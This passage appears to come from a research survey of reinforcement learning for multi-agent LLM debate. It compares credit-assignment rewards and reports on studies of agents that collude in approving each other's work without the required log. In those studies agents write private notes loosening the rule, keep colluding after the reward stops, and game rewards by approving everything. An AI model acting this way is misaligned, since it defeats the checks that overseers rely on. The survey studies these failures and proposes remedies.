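|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
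| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | – |

With Llama and the larger Qwen2.5, the CCPO-trained Solver alone did slightly better than the whole team trained with a shared reward, by one and three questions out of 500. The gains from CCPO are between five and eleven questions, and each figure comes from a single run. Results elsewhere are mixed. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems, CCPO raised Llama's accuracy from 25.0% to 35.0% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 57.5% to 45.0%. CCPO also needs extra attempts and checks for every question, and the comparison doesn't give the shared reward the same compute.

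### Agents that grade each other, within limits

The same researchers tried a cheaper way of dividing the credit, called SEPO. After each exchange, the Thinker and the Solver each grade their own contribution and their partner's. SEPO mixes the two grades that an agent received and turns the results into weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to one. An agent's bonus $b$ is the amount by which its weight exceeds its average in the group. A rule-based check scores the final answer, and the reward is

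$$r = \begin{cases} +1 + 0.2\,b & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 - 0.2\,b & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

An agent with a large weight thus gets more of the credit for a success and more of the blame for a failure.

The factor of 0.2 keeps the grades from outweighing correctness. The bonus is between $-1$ and 1, so a right answer always scores between 0.8 and 1.2 and a wrong one between $-1.2$ and $-0.8$. An agent therefore can't praise itself enough to make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. With a factor of 2, an agent could lose 2 points by getting the answer wrong and more than recover them through the grades.

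Because the weights add up to one, the agents also can't gain by praising each other. If both give top marks to everyone, each still has a weight of one half. But an agent can gain by boasting. Suppose self-grades and partner grades count equally, and both agents normally give 0.5 to themselves and each other. If the Thinker starts giving itself 1 and the Solver 0, its mixed grade rises to 0.75 and the Solver's falls to 0.25, so the Thinker's weight becomes 0.75. If the group's average weight is still 0.5, this adds 0.05 to the Thinker's reward after a success and subtracts 0.05 after a failure. Boasting therefore raises its expected reward on any question the team answers correctly more than half the time.

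The limit can also fail when all attempts at a question succeed or all fail, because only the grades then distinguish the attempts. Once GRPO divides by the standard deviation, four rewards of 1.02, 1.02, 0.98 and 0.98 become advantages of $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$, the same as in a group with two right and two wrong answers. Unless training skips such groups or leaves out the division, the grades affect training on these questions as strongly as correctness does on others.

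Li and colleagues compared the three rewards using GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies the clipping limit to whole answers instead of single tokens. These are their results, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Thinker and Solver | Shared reward | CCPO | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.9% | 34.2% | 32.9% |
| Both Olmo-3-7B | 60.1% | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| One of each | 58.0% | 60.4% | 59.5% |

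The largest difference is CCPO's 2.4-point lead with the mixed pair, and most of that comes from four problems in two small benchmarks. On this evidence, neither way of dividing credit is clearly better than not dividing it.

### Paying a critic to beat the first answers

*MADA-RL* also rewards an agent for what it adds, but gets the comparison almost for free. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained three generators, which answer the question independently, and three critics, which read those answers and write their own. The generators train first, each alone on its own 7,500 problems. When the critics train, the generators' answers are already there, and the share of them that is right, $\text{acc}_G$, shows how well the team would have done without a critic. A critic's advantage is

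$$A_C = 2\,(\text{correct} - \text{acc}_G) + L$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and $L$ is a length term. For right answers, $L$ runs from $+0.5$ for the shortest in the group to $-0.5$ for the longest. Wrong answers never gain from being short. Without the length term, the advantages are as follows.

| Generators that were right | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
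| 2 of 3 | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −2.00 |

Correcting a unanimous mistake brings the largest gain, and overturning a unanimous right answer brings the largest loss, but the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 2 in every row. As in CCPO, the comparison doesn't depend on what the critic writes, so it leaves the critic's best behaviour unchanged. It does affect how noisy training is and which answers change the model most. One side effect is that a right critic's advantage in the last row consists entirely of the length term.

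Pulici and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. They compared the result with versions of the same model that had each trained alone, and ran those in the same six-agent debate. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and all agents, without a vote.

| | Answering alone | In debate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.1% | 39.9% |
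| MADA-RL | 36.7% | 41.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| DeepScaleR | 39.3% | 44.3% |

MADA-RL improved the debate by 2.0 points, which is unlikely to be chance ($p < 0.001$). The two strongest rivals, STILL-3 and DeepScaleR, did better, although they had not been trained to debate. DeepScaleR gained 5.0 points from debating, almost as much as MADA-RL's 5.2. Both rivals were trained on more data, and their training updated all 1.78 billion parameters, whereas MADA-RL's adapters have 110 million in total. When Pulici and colleagues retrained the rivals with adapters, STILL-3 reached 41.3% in debate and DeepScaleR 40.5%.

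The new advantage accounts for less than the full 2.0-point improvement. Critics trained with the ordinary GRPO advantage reached 41.1%, and the remaining 0.8-point difference could be chance ($p = 0.095$). Pulici and colleagues also note that their critics overturned the generators' mistakes more often than any other model's, on 19.6% of questions compared with 18.5% for the starting model. That comparison leaves out the critics trained with the ordinary advantage, so it can't show which part of the training was responsible. The debate uses about 34,000 tokens per question, and the researchers have not compared it with a majority vote that uses the same number.

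### UMAD: help counts for a quarter

MADA-RL never rewards a generator for being useful to a critic. UMAD, the method Qiao and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rewards every answer both for being right and for helping. A rule-based check scores each agent in each turn. With $N$ agents, the reward for agent $i$ at turn $t$ is

$$r_{i,t} = \text{correct}_{i,t} + \frac{0.25}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\big(\text{acc}_{j,t+1} - \text{acc}_{j,t}\big)$$

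The bracketed term is the change in a partner's accuracy from this turn to the next, averaged over several parallel debates on the same question. One passage of the paper describes a team total as the starting point, but the algorithm starts with the agent's own correctness. In a two-agent debate, an agent should accept a 10-point drop in its own accuracy only if doing so raises its partner's next accuracy by more than 40 points. Under MAPoRL's reward in a two-turn debate, a 20-point gain for the partner would justify the same drop, even before counting any benefit to the agent's own next answer.

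UMAD accounts for uncertainty in a separate step. It calculates how improbable an answer's tokens were, on average, under the model that wrote them, and expresses this as a number of standard deviations $u$ from the group's average. It then multiplies the answer's advantage by $e^{-0.25u}$. This factor is 0.78 for an answer one standard deviation more uncertain than average, and 1.28 for an answer one standard deviation less uncertain. The factor never changes the advantage's sign, so it strengthens both the reward for confident right answers and the penalty for confident wrong ones.

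Training used two-turn debates, so only first answers could earn the influence reward. Qiao and colleagues then tested five-turn debates between Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger Qwen3-4B. The models in the comparison pair were trained separately, for 15 passes through the data instead of UMAD's two, and debated each other only in the test. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| | Weaker agent, first answer | Weaker agent, fifth answer | Stronger agent, first answer | Stronger agent, fifth answer |
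|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 38.3% | 60.2% | 59.3% | 67.8% |
| UMAD | 37.6% | 66.5% | 54.1% | 65.8% |
| UMAD without the uncertainty factor | 38.5% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 66.8% |
| UMAD without the influence reward | 37.3% | 55.9% | 55.7% | 64.8% |

UMAD's agents gave no better first answers than the separately trained agents, but UMAD's weaker agent learned to improve its answers far more through debate. Its final answers were much better than its partner's first ones, so it didn't simply copy them. For someone who needs only one good answer, the stronger agent from the separately trained pair is still the better choice.

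The last two rows are harder to explain. Training with a plain team reward and neither addition brought the weaker agent to 60.2%. Each addition alone did worse than that, and the two together did better. The parts may need each other, as Qiao and colleagues conclude, or some training runs may have gone badly. The reported error margins can't rule out the second explanation, because they cover repeated tests of the trained models, not repeated training.

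UMAD's method of forming groups also adds noise. Each parallel debate continues with a single answer per agent, so by the second turn GRPO compares revisions of different first answers. When both agents were copies of Qwen2.5-3B, the gains over untrained debate were small. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the agents having too little information to exchange.

### One model that argues with itself

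All these methods train a team, or at least agents with separate jobs. Self-debate reinforcement learning (SDRL), published by Liu and colleagues in January 2026, trains a single model. The model answers a question eight times. A program picks one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common, puts them in random order, and presents them as two sides of a debate. Without the random order, the model could learn to choose by position, because the most common answer is more often right. The model then writes several new responses to this exchange. Right answers earn $+1$ and wrong ones $-1$ in both turns.

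This removes many of the problems of co-training, because the model has no partner whose behaviour keeps changing and nobody to free-ride on. Training compares each second-turn response with others to the same pair of answers, and most of the chosen pairs contain a real disagreement. The user also gets a single model instead of a team of models that must be used together.

In Liu and colleagues' version of the urn model, the better judgment that SDRL aims for raises an agent's expected belief in the right answer by

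$$\frac{\delta}{S + C}$$

in each turn. Here $S$ is the number of balls already in the agent's urn, $C$ is the number it adds, and $\delta$ is how many more right balls its own judgment contributes than its current belief would. Take an agent with five balls and a belief of 60%. It adds three balls for the answers it reads and one for its own judgment, which is right 80% of the time. Its expected belief rises by $0.2/9$, to 62.2%. The next gain is only 1.4 points, since the urn is fuller and the belief is closer to 80%. Together with the growing similarity of the agents' answers, which weakens the final vote, this would explain why debates tend to improve for a few turns and then stop or get worse.

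The main experiments compare models trained with SDRL to the same models trained only to answer alone, with DAPO, a refined form of GRPO. Five copies of each model answered, read each other's answers and revised their own once. These are the averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Trained alone: vote on first answers | Trained alone: vote after debate | SDRL: vote on first answers | SDRL: vote after debate |
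|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate barely improved the models trained alone, as the martingale result would predict, but it added 1.7 to 4.9 points for those trained with SDRL. The extra text SDRL trains on per step doesn't explain the difference, since the 4-billion-parameter model trained with SDRL reached 55.8% in debate after 125 steps, while the one trained alone reached only 52.9% after 200.

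The debate uses ten responses per question and the vote five, so these figures still don't show that debating is the best use of the compute. A fair test would have used ten responses in both. With 32 responses per problem (four on MATH500), a vote by the SDRL-trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.0%, more than the debate achieved.

The skill carries over to unfamiliar partners. A team of three SDRL-trained Qwen3-4B agents and two trained only individually scored 56.9%, nearly as high as a team of five SDRL agents. After the agents trained only on mathematics, their average debate accuracy on four tests of other subjects also rose from 70.7% to 73.8%.

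SDRL doesn't teach a model to write for a reader. A first answer gets the same reward whether or not it helps the next one, so any improvement in clarity would be accidental. The main experiments also don't include a team of agents trained together, and they don't show how much a direct reward for helping would add.

### One debate under five rewards

The serum question shows how differently these rewards score the same text. Its answer is 8 (five new arms plus three new legs). Suppose agent A writes a first answer, and agent B reads it and gives the team's final answer. On its own, B is right half the time. The table gives A's average reward for four possible first answers. The MAPoRL values assume that the verifier is perfect and that A's second answer is right as often as B's. The last column applies to SDRL. It also applies to MADA-RL's generators, except for the scale of their reward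 and the length term.

| What A writes | B is then right | Shared reward | CCPO's difference | MAPoRL, influence-aware | UMAD | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution, 8 | 90% | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Just "8" | 60% | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Right subtotals, wrong total | 80% | 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Persuasive mistake | 20% | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0 |

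The shared reward and CCPO's difference are 0.5 apart in every row, so they rank the answers the same way. Both score the subtotals higher than the bare "8", because the subtotals help B more and only B's answer counts. The other three score the bare "8" higher.

The first ranking is the right one for the team's result, but it takes much longer to learn because B's success varies from one debate to the next. Training would need about 40 debates with each kind of answer before the gap between 80% and 60% was twice its standard error. A rule-based check immediately distinguishes the correct "8" from the wrong total. UMAD's small weight on helping is a compromise that gives the agent a clear signal about its own work and a weaker one about its partner's.

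MADA-RL applies its comparison to B. B's advantage for answering 8 is $+2$ if A's total was wrong and zero if A had already written 8. Under SEPO, B would receive between 0.8 and 1.2 for the correct answer in either case, depending on the grades.

### Training against a bad partner

A better reward doesn't help an agent that has learned to depend on one particular partner. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* that co-training encourages this dependence. Their simplest example is a game in which both agents earn 1 if at least one of them works, but working reduces an agent's own reward by 0.4. An agent that works earns 0.6 whatever its partner does. If the partner works 90% of the time, an agent that does nothing earns 0.9 on average. As one agent becomes more reliable, the other has less reason to work, until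 one does everything. That pair does well together, but if two idle agents from different pairs are matched, neither works and both earn nothing.

Their remedy, SRPO, trains each agent for a somewhat worse partner than the one it has. If $x_i$ is the agent's policy, $x_{-i}$ its partner's and $U$ the ordinary expected reward, the agent maximises

$$\min_{p}\Big[\,U(x_i, p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,x_{-i})\Big]$$

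An imaginary adversary chooses the partner's behaviour $p$ to hurt the agent, but is penalised for every departure from what the real partner does. The number $\tau$ sets how cautious the agent is. A small $\tau$ means a heavy penalty, which keeps the adversary close to the real partner. As $\tau$ grows, the penalty weakens, until the adversary can choose almost anything the partner might conceivably do.

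In the game, the minimum has a simple form. For an idle agent whose partner works 90% of the time, it is

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\big(0.9\,e^{-\tau} + 0.1\big)$$

With $\tau = 1$, the adversary lowers the partner's working rate to 77% and idling is worth 0.84, more than the 0.6 for working. With $\tau = 4$, the rate falls to 14% and idling is worth 0.54, so the agent does better by working. If the partner never failed, any failure would carry an infinite penalty and idling would still be worth 1. The partner's behaviour therefore needs some randomness, which the theory provides by rewarding both agents for varying their actions.

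Qu and colleagues prove that enough caution limits free-riding in every symmetric two-agent game with a shared reward, a private cost of effort and a finite number of actions. At any stable outcome, the gap between the two agents' costs can't exceed a limit that shrinks as $\tau$ grows, and halving that limit requires making $\tau$ four times as large. A second theorem, for a different class of games, shows that caution can also increase the shared reward, because the agents put in more effort. Too much caution makes them worse off, because they bear the cost of unnecessary effort.

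In practice, SRPO trains a second model to play the adversary for each agent. The agent practises with this adversary, and a penalty keeps the adversary close to the real partner's current policy. Qu and colleagues first tried this in a simple kitchen game, in which two agents earn points for putting onions in a pot and lose points for moving. After ordinary co-training, one agent avoided moving and left the work to the other in all 30 runs. With SRPO, both agents worked, and they also did well with partners from other runs. Training with a varied population of partners, the more usual remedy, took more compute and did worse.

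They then trained Qwen models of four sizes to debate GSM8K questions and paired each model with partners it had not trained with. A question counts as solved only if both agents end with the right answer.

| Pair (billions of parameters) | Ordinary co-training | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.2% | 61.5% |
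| 0.6 and 4 | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.6% | 73.2% |

SRPO was better in all six pairings, usually by two to four points. When the agents disagreed after the first turn and one of them was right, debates with SRPO ended more often with both right and less often with both wrong. The error margins are all below one point, but they come from five tests of the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the results, including the single gain of 14 points, would change if the training were repeated.

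The theorem also doesn't cover these runs. Debates don't normally penalise agents for effort, and Qu and colleagues set the reward for varied behaviour to zero. The mechanism may still work, because language models vary their answers anyway. Requiring both agents to be right also favours pairs in which the weak agent copies the strong one, which may be why the smallest model did so well with the largest.

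A harder test paired each trained agent with a small Llama model that had no debate training. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent was right 55.2% of the time after ordinary co-training and 63.4% after SRPO. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, the same Qwen model without any training solved 83% of GSM8K questions alone. Different prompts may explain part of that gap, but listening to a weak partner seems to have lowered even the cautious SRPO agent's accuracy by far more than SRPO raised it.

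## Autumn 2026: agents that approve each other's work unchecked

Most of the rewards so far come from a check outside the group, either a trained verifier or a program that has the correct answer. But agents may have to check one another, for example when one reviews another's code and there is no answer key. Several papers from autumn 2026 study this situation using a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026).

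### A log that never arrives

Two agents play ten episodes. In each episode, both complete a task of their own, such as checking a short program for a bug, and then accept or reject the other's work. They may accept only after receiving the complete log of the other agent's tool calls. But each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, and a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, so the rule requires them to reject.

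After the verdicts, both agents receive 10 points for every correct verdict and are told which ones were correct. An agent that follows the rule and rejects good work therefore learns that its verdict was wrong. Each agent then writes a private note about the episode, which stays in its memory with the rest of the history.

Shi and colleagues tested ten models. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 93.6% of runs, both agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once. On the ten task sequences for which Luo and colleagues give results by model, both agents accepted in an average of 62.9% of episodes, from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

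Shi and colleagues kept the models' weights fixed, so only the contents of the agents' memory changed. The private notes seem to matter most. Of 100 agents built on Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a note loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 64% of the time after such a note, compared with 11% after other notes.

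### What the feedback rewards

An agent that has not seen the log can only guess whether its partner's work is right. If the partner is right 87% of the time, accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. Each agent receives the points for both verdicts, so agents in a pair that always accepts average 17.4 points each per episode, compared with 2.6 in a pair that follows the rule and rejects both times.

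If one agent switches to accepting while its partner keeps rejecting, both agents' totals rise from 2.6 to 10, so neither needs the other's cooperation to gain. This fits the broad definition of collusion, since the two jointly break a rule and both benefit, but they aren't exchanging favours.

A designer might try to fix this with a penalty for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues put the rewards on a scale where a right verdict earns $+1$ and a wrong one $-1$, and subtract a further $\lambda$ when an agent accepts faulty work. If the partner is right with probability $p$, rejecting is better only when

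$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

| Partner's work is right | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

At 87%, the penalty would be about 57 of the game's points for each faulty piece of work. A penalty large enough for one model becomes too small when that model improves.

This suggests that more capable agents should collude more, but the evidence from the ten models is weak. Their task success and collusion rates have a correlation of about 0.46, which could easily be chance with so few models. All ten solve at least 82% of their tasks, so accepting brings a high reward for all of them.

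A similar problem arises when checking is possible but takes effort. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, study checkers who can only pass or fail work, when honest work always passes. They prove that if checking takes any effort, no payment scheme has a stable outcome in which workers are always honest and checkers always check. If all workers are honest, checkers can save effort by approving everything unchecked, and workers can then gain by cheating.

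One proposed remedy is to plant errors for checkers to find. Suppose a checker loses 1 point for each check and gains 10 for each error it finds. Checking then raises its expected score only if more than 10% of the work is faulty. If workers make errors in 2% of cases, the designer has to plant enough additional errors to bring the total above 10%.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether removing the feedback ends the collusion. It used a shorter version of the game, with only code-checking tasks and two messages per agent. Cahyono saved each pair's history when both agents had accepted for the second time, then resumed that same history under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted, for 15 histories per model.

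| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

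Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of 150 episodes per model. The reward therefore starts the collusion, but the agents' memory can keep it going.

The penalty applied whenever an agent accepted work without checking the log, whether or not the work was faulty. At 87% accuracy, accepting this way earns $-1.3$ on average after the penalty, while rejecting still earns $+1.3$. Rejecting would be better at any level of accuracy, yet the unexplained penalty had no significant effect. The agents had only four episodes to learn from it, so a longer test might have given a different result.

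Wiping only part of the agents' memory often failed to stop the collusion. Removing past messages eliminated it in GPT-6-Luna and reduced it to 45% in Gemini, but it stayed at 100% in DeepSeek. Deleting the private notes made little difference, although such notes usually come before the first acceptance. By the time the notes are deleted, the agents' recorded verdicts and reasons also contain the looser version of the rule.

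Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. With the reward stopped, the new agents never accepted, but the remaining agents still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts, in the same order as the table. With the reward continuing, collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run, whether one or both agents were new.

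These agents do not appear to protect their partners in general. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked the agents whether the complete log had arrived. All 60 answers were truthful, even though the partner would lose 10 points for a truthful "no". The same agents had just accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, so they seem to have learned that a summary is good enough for accepting work.

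Repairing the message channel was the most effective remedy. Once complete logs could get through, agents with a history of collusion accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work, and agents with wiped memories accepted none. The test's settings list scripted delivery, so the log apparently always arrived. A wider channel may not be enough when agents have to send their own logs. Luo and colleagues also ran the original game with room for the whole log, and untrained agents delivered it only half the time. When the complete log didn't arrive, their partners accepted the work anyway in 95 of 100 cases.

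### PROVE: rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

Luo and colleagues instead train the agents to follow the rule, without changing the game, its feedback or the agents' memory. The agents still see the original points, but training uses a different reward for each verdict.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work is right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work is faulty | −1 | +1 |
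| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting scores one point more than accepting, however reliable the partner is. With the log, a correct verdict scores more than rejecting without it, so rejecting everything isn't the best policy when the log can be sent. A program checks whether the log has arrived by searching the messages for an exact copy, so no language model judges the evidence.

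A single interaction contains hundreds of outputs and only two verdicts per episode. PROVE therefore rewards each output for the result it most directly affects:

- A message earns the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it can contain evidence for the partner or a request for evidence.
- A private note earns the reward of the agent's next verdict.
- A step in the agent's own task earns $+1$ if its answer to the task is right and $-1$ if it is wrong.

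GRPO then compares each output with the outputs at the same point in three other runs of the same tasks. A good rejection earns credit even if the agent gives in later. But if all four runs receive the same reward at some point, such as when every agent accepts without the log, that point provides no training signal. The method therefore needs some agents that still reject. Luo and colleagues trained on six-episode interactions because untrained agents first collude between the second and sixth episodes.

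### From 65% to 1%, and what remains

Qwen3.6-27B was trained on 192 interactions and tested on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. In the version where the log cannot be sent, both agents accepted in 65 of 100 episodes before training and in one afterwards. The share of individual verdicts that accepted without the log fell from 72.5% to 5.5%.

Across both versions of the game, the agents solved 87.0% of their own tasks before training and 86.5% after. The margin of error for this change runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so the test detected no loss but can't rule out a small one.

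The trained agents rejected more often, so they received more than three times as many messages saying that a rejection was wrong. After such a message, they wrote a note loosening the rule 32% of the time, down from 78%. When they wrote one, they accepted in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%. A keyword search identified these notes, so the figures are approximate.

The effect holds when only one agent has been trained. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69.0%. The trained model also followed the rule when Luo and colleagues reworded it or changed the message limit to 100 or 400 characters.

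One ablation removed the reward for the agents' own tasks. The table compares the results after four of the twelve training updates, in six-episode games.

| | Both agents accept | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| PROVE | 8.3% | 86.7% |
| PROVE without the task reward | 25.0% | 80.8% |

Training the model only on checking seems to have made it worse at its own work, because both jobs use the same weights. Luo and colleagues trained each version once, so variation between runs could explain part of the difference. They did not train a comparison model with an outcome-based reward, with or without a harm penalty. The case for rewarding evidence instead of outcomes therefore rests on the incentive calculation rather than a direct comparison.

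**Results are weaker where the log can be sent.** The published percentages convert into these counts, out of 200 verdicts for each model.

| | Untrained | PROVE |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts without a complete log | 100 | 83 |
| Of these, accepted | 95 | 66 |
| Faulty pieces of work | 26 | 28 |
| Of these, accepted | 18 | 15 |

When a strict text comparison marked the log as incomplete, the trained agents still accepted 80% of the time, but this figure overstates the problem. In 24 of the 66 acceptances, the complete log had arrived in a slightly different text format, and in another 18, at least nine-tenths of it had arrived. In the remaining 24, more than a tenth of the log was missing.

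The trained agents also accepted more than half of the faulty work, including seven pieces for which they had the complete log. Luo and colleagues report that the overall rejection rate for faulty work rose from 25.0% to 70.4%, but most of that increase comes from the version where the log can't be sent and the agents reject nearly everything.

Agents can approve work unchecked because the reward depends on whether the log arrived, not on whether anyone read it. An agent that accepts every complete log unread earns $0.87 - 0.13 = 0.74$ on average. Reading the logs can add at most 0.26, by catching the faulty work. Evidence-based rewards remove the incentive to accept work without a log, but once the log arrives, the checker can again be rewarded for accepting the work unchecked.

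PROVE also needs a rule whose evidence a program can verify, such as a requirement that code pass its tests before approval. Luo and colleagues recommend signed or append-only logs so that agents can't alter the evidence. They tested one game with pairs of agents, so it is unknown whether the trained behaviour carries over to a different rule or a larger group.

### What happened when discussing agents judged each other

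In all these experiments, the agents check separate tasks rather than debate one question. The closest observation from training agents that discuss the same question comes from CoMAS, a method by Xue and colleagues. One agent proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a scoring step determines who was right. The solver's and critic's rewards add up to one, so the two agents can't both gain from approving a bad solution.

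One ablation removed the scoring step. Evaluators then labelled each solution correct or incorrect. The solver's reward was the share of "correct" labels, and the evaluators earned a reward for agreeing with each other. All the agents therefore received the maximum reward if the evaluators labelled every solution correct. The average reward rose from about 0.8 towards 1.0 as the agents learned to approve everything.

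In one case, the question asked for the voltage across a copper strip in a magnetic field. The solver answered 0.95 volts, which is the field strength given in the question with the unit changed to volts. The correct value is about 16 millionths of a volt. Both evaluators approved the answer, including one that began by saying there was a calculation error.

Training on this reward did not improve the model. Answering alone, the model averaged 54.1% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 54.2% before training. The full method averaged 55.7% when trained with four agents and 54.5% with two. The two-agent result is the closer comparison, because the ablations were reportedly run with two agents.

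Opposed rewards kept the agents from approving everything, but they didn't make the scores accurate. At the last measurement, 50.1% of the solutions scored as correct were correct, while the model's overall accuracy was 45.8%. Agents that judge each other can also become stricter, as they did when Xue and colleagues removed the criticism step and kept the scoring. In one example, they gave the lowest score to an answer that was right except for rounding.

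Rewarding agreement can also improve accuracy. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model debate each question and then rewarded answers that matched the final majority. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised debate accuracy on GSM8K from 74.0% to 84.2%, about as much as training with the correct answers, which gave 83.2%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 44.8%, compared with 48.6% when training with the correct answers.

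The agents also agreed more often. For a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the share of unanimous debates rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Accuracy also rose, so this was not just empty agreement. Part of the change, however, came from more answers fitting within the 256-token limit.

A likely reason this didn't lead to collusion is that Samanta and colleagues recorded the majority answers before each training phase. Agents could earn the reward only by matching an answer the earlier debate had settled. They couldn't change the target by agreeing on an easier answer.

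*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that earned a reward whenever its answer matched the majority of its own current answers, so the target changed as the model did. The model eventually answered 0 to unrelated science questions, sometimes after working out the right answer in its reasoning. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed. The experiment involved a single model, not a debate, but several agents rewarded for their current agreement could learn to do the same.

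### What this means for debate

MAPoRL's agents have little to gain from approving each other's work unchecked. Their verifier is outside the group, so they cannot trade approval with it for higher scores. Its errors can still reward several agents for the same mistake, but the agents gain nothing merely by declaring each other right. The influence-aware reward and the transition bonuses also depend on the verifier's scores rather than the agents' opinions of the answers.

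The risk grows when agents' grades of each other's work become part of the reward. SEPO limits this risk by using a rule-based check to determine whether the reward is positive or negative, and Li and colleagues stress that the agents' grades don't replace that check.

If debaters were rewarded for every correct verdict on each other's answers, they would have less reason to check as those answers improved. When 81% of answers are right, as in MAPoRL's final turn on GSM8K, an agent that approves everything gives the right verdict 81% of the time. An agent that checks as accurately as MAPoRL's verifier is right 91% of the time, a gain of 10 percentage points. Once 95% of answers are right, approving everything is 4 points more accurate than that agent.

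PROVE's reward wouldn't solve this problem in an ordinary debate. Debaters already receive each other's full answers, which is equivalent to always having the log. A program could still require a verdict to quote the step it relies on, but an agent can quote a step without checking it.

Rewarding an agent for matching another agent's verdict is worse. This problem is known from research on students grading each other. Suppose half of all answers are right, and careful checking gives the right verdict 80% of the time but carries an effort penalty of 0.03. Two careful checkers with independent errors agree 68% of the time, but two that judge by an irrelevant feature, such as length, can agree every time.

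Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no payment scheme in a very general class can rule this out using only the graders' reports. They recommend comparing some verdicts with a trusted one and paying a fixed amount for the rest. In the example, careful checking then earns $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ more than guessing on each compared verdict, so comparing just over 10% of verdicts is enough to cover the effort. If the other verdicts earn a reward for agreement instead, more than 56% of verdicts must be compared before careful checkers earn more than lazy ones.

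*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out that this argument assumes lazy graders agree perfectly, and that researchers have since designed payment schemes to discourage agreement without effort. Copies of one language model might come much closer to perfect agreement than human graders. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) found that scores based on predicting peers' answers rise with accuracy across subjects. Those tests scored ready-made models, so they don't show whether the scores would stay reliable after a model was trained to raise them.

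An experiment with a single model suggests that even a few trusted comparisons can be very effective. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model rewarded according to its own evaluations learned to get wrong solutions approved, and its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Including known answers for 1% of the questions prevented the collapse.

Planted errors would also suit debate, since ACC-Collab already has a way to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. If a designer added enough of them to make half of all answers wrong, an agent that approved everything would be right only 50% of the time, while the agent that checks with 91% accuracy would still be right 91% of the time. Park and colleagues balanced their verifier's training data for the same reason.
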